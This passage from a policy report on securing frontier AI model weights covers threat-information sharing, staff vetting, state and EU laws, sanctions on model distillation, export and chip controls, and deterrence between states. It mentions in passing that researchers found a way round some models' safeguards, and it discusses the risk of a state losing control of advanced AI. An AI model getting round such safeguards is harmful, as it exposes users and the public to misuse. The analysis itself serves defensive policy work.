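*AI Security Priorities* draws on interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked information sharing among their top priorities. Government agencies would warn companies about the attackers and methods they see, and companies would report intrusions to the agencies and to each other. A company that discovers an attack often keeps it to itself, so its competitors learn of the threat only when they are attacked the same way. Banks, hospitals and energy companies have permanent centres for exchanging such warnings. AI companies have the Frontier Model Forum, but only some developers belong to it and it does little day-to-day security work. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to help frontier developers, and the data centres that hold their weights,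 detect threats.

An agency's warning may reveal how the agency learned of the threat, so the most useful warnings are often the hardest to share. Companies worry that talking to competitors could break competition law or expose them to lawsuits. A sharing centre would also be a tempting target, because its files would describe weaknesses at several developers.

Vetting staff shows similar promise but would be more burdensome. An ordinary commercial check covers criminal records and past employment. An American security clearance also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and may include a lie-detector test. Ordinary checks can miss impostors, and the agenda cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs. It suggests either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts or offering a narrower government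 check, such as one for links to foreign intelligence. Clearances would also let staff read classified warnings. Some of this work has begun, but no general system exists for AI companies.

Even a good check would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose two of a company's 1,000 employees are spies, and the check catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and one or two spies. Many of the innocent people flagged would probably have family abroad. The agenda warns that overly strict vetting could slow research, put off talented people and leave too much depending on the few who pass.

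The agenda also proposes that companies use secure sites run by the Department of Energy and that government hackers test their defences. It estimates that private investment could get a company to SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. That is slower than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. The paper discloses that several contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations.

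### Legal duties to protect weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by promising modest security and delivering it.

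SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the developer could have no duty under that clause to report the theft, even if it knew about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could be especially helpful for security because outsiders can see so little of it, as Anthropic's objection to the December reviews showed.

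The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code must name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code does not specify how skilled an insider a company must be able to stop, and Anthropic has signed it although its ASL-3 standard leaves out sophisticated insiders. Signatories must make a first report of a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, in line with the sceptics' argument that guarding such a model achieves little. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover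 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these rules expressly requires a company to withstand attacks by a leading state. War on the Rocks (2025) argued that transparency rules cannot protect AI companies from Chinese espionage, and that governments should treat these companies more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary businesses. The article is right about prevention, but reporting is still useful because a government cannot punish a theft or warn other companies about it if the victim keeps quiet.

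Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed stronger duties for developers in the United States. A developer would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if it harmed nobody. It would also have to test its defences regularly, including against insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness it found and whether it had fixed them. Outside evaluators with access to less protected versions of a model would need matching security. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, and the companies that host models, to secure the systems they control. Both companies have accepted a legal duty in principle. Anthropic's proposal scales security to "the consequences of compromise" but leaves someone else to decide the actual level.

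### Prosecution and sanctions

Criminal law works best against people within reach of the police. American prosecutors could convict Linwei Ding because he was in California, though he received less than a year in prison. Distillers are mostly in China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access may fit their conduct better than charges of stealing trade secrets, since they used fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions. But it concedes that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China.

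The article prefers economic penalties that become harsher in stages:

- The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests.
- The president would then bar American cloud companies from selling the listed firms computing power for training, and sanction individuals who ran the campaigns.
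- If the companies carried on, the government would freeze their American assets and threaten foreign cloud providers that kept serving them.

Each stage would come with clear conditions for lifting the penalties, so that a sanctioned company would still have a reason to change its behaviour.

The Entity List has a discouraging record in AI. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025. According to Anthropic, Z.ai was still distilling Claude in the middle of 2026, and in August it released one of the best open-weight hacking models. The listing may have made chips harder for the company to get, but it didn't stop the copying or the release. Other Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed and continued to operate through them. A US rule automatically extended restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, but the government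 suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

China can also retaliate. American AI companies sell little there, so its more effective response would be to restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process. A government considering harsh sanctions would therefore have to weigh more than the AI industry's losses.

Sanctions are a better response to distillation than to theft by an intelligence agency. A company that trains its model on answers copied from another company's model usually wants foreign customers, investors and chips. Sanctions can cut off its access to all three, but an agency that uses a stolen model in private has no customers to lose.

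### Export controls on weights

Export controls on model weights can make theft harder, even though thieves will ignore them. The controls limit where a developer may store copies and make it illegal for the developer or its staff to hand one over abroad without a licence.

In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, created the first controls on the weights of advanced closed models. They applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. A developer would generally have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. Officials would normally have refused a licence unless the destination was one of 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Open-weight models were exempt.

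The controls never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which included them. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Between those dates, the same administration used export law far more aggressively. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the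 requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, the department let selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, in a letter described in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). By July 1 it had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic improved its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

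Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a question to a model never sees its weights, architecture or code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology from a model's answers, but the rules on foreigners inside the United States already exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reverse-engineer it in a similar way. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department explicit power over some forms of remote access.

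Most lawyers who have written about the question think that handing over a model's weights is more clearly an export than letting foreigners use the model. Yet as of late 2026, the government has abolished its specific control on weights and claimed the power to stop foreigners from using a model, for which the legal basis is much weaker.

### Limits on chips

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. For stolen weights, the most obvious chokepoint is the chips needed to run them.

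The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies can rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that second requirement if they report the sales.

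Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a large amount at 12 million on the bureau's scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The bureau says it aims to stop companies from training advanced models, and a frontier training run uses far more chips than that. But 760 would be enough to use a stolen model. At the invented rates in the earlier example, where one chip served 20 agents, they would run about 15,000 agents at once. A limit that badly hampers a company building its own model may therefore barely affect a hacking team that has stolen one.

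Smuggling and policy changes weaken the limits further. Just Security cites an American official who said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. In January, the administration had made it easier for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. Chips sold while the rules are relaxed stay in China when the rules tighten again.

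### Deterrence between states

If a government cannot block every theft, it can try to deter theft by threatening consequences. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a national strategy with a detailed secret plan for officials and a shorter public warning for adversaries. Responses could include sanctions and diplomatic measures. According to the paper, the United States has made no clear commitment about what it would do if a state stole model weights, and no office is responsible for deciding.

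The better a company's own security, the less severe a punishment its government has to threaten to deter theft. Suppose stolen weights are worth $1 billion to a state, an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the victim's government identifies and punishes 30% of attempts. The expected gain is $500 million, so the punishment has to cost the thief more than about $1.7 billion. If better security cuts the chance of success to 10%, a punishment of about $330 million is enough. Better security therefore also makes the government's threats more believable, because governments are more likely to carry out moderate ones.

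According to the paper, American agencies can usually identify the attacker but often cannot prove it to others without exposing their sources. A public warning might also backfire by revealing which companies are worth attacking.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much more drastic form of deterrence in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They reason that a country that built AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing its data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter any country from trying to race ahead alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,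 and argue that it already exists. They also want states to keep weights and chips away from terrorists.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. The AI version would require a government to strike first, on uncertain evidence about another country's research, and could start the war it was meant to prevent. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that governments might not notice a decisive advance in time, especially if it came from a better method rather than a visibly larger data centre.

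Under this theory, each country has to know roughly how far the others have got, and espionage is one way to find out. Security strong enough to stop theft could also hide a project's progress and tempt a frightened rival to attack early. The theory would therefore work better with agreed inspections than with complete secrecy, but inspections would need a kind of cooperation that is hard to expect under the theory's pessimistic assumptions about states.

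### Rules that bind rivals too

In its policy, Anthropic already anticipates a regime that would hold a thief to the same limits as the developer. *AI Security Priorities* points out that companies cannot conduct foreign relations, so only governments can create such a regime across borders.

Penalties can make cooperation much easier. In the earlier example, a company had to be more than 80% sure its rival would be careful before being careful itself, because a careless company could steal from a careful one. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 3 points on any careless company, that threshold falls to 20%. If inspectors catch only half of the careless companies, the threshold falls only to 50%.

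Violations of a ban on possessing stolen model weights would be difficult to detect. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a copy of a model fits on a few hard drives, and a large data centre running a stolen model may look much like one running a legal model. Rules on how countries use large data centres would be easier to check, but they would miss small operations.

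No such regime covers the United States and China. The European Union's Act is a partial example, because it applies to any company that sells its models in Europe, including Chinese companies. But it does not apply to military or national security uses, which include most of what an intelligence agency would do with a stolen model. OpenAI said in October that it wanted developers to pace their progress collectively, with government monitoring and international cooperation, and promised detailed proposals soon.

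### Costs and objections

The June order showed how badly government protection can go wrong. At an AI company with staff from many countries, some of the people who built its best models would have been unable to use them. The order came ten days after President Trump told agencies to develop a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can now suspend a product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen, and calls for Congress to set lasting rules. A government that can cut off a model to protect national security can also do it to punish a company it dislikes. Public criteria and quick access to a court would reduce that risk while letting the government keep the power.

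Other countries have even less say. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without notice or compensation. They estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so most others cannot replace an American model with one of their own. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, with open-weight models as a fallback. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their safeguards are easy to remove. If America protects its models by making access unreliable for its allies, it may push them towards models that nobody can restrict.

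Governments lose secrets too. The hacking tools behind WannaCry leaked from the National Security Agency, one of the agencies that would advise AI companies. An agency can give advice and share warnings without holding a copy of the weights, and there is a good case that it should not hold one.

Another objection is that companies need not wait for the state. Anne Neuberger, as reported by Faisal, holds that companies could already do much more and that the government should require it. The estimates in *AI Security Priorities* support her view. If a company can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 within three using its own money, a shortage of government help does not explain why the two leading developers were still at or just below SL3 in December 2026, two and a half years after RAND published the scale.

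*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government could do this without paying for all of the security or taking over the companies. A law could set deadlines for SL3 and SL4, which would also keep a careful company from losing ground to competitors that spend less on security. The government could then concentrate its money and expertise on SL5, which companies cannot reach alone.
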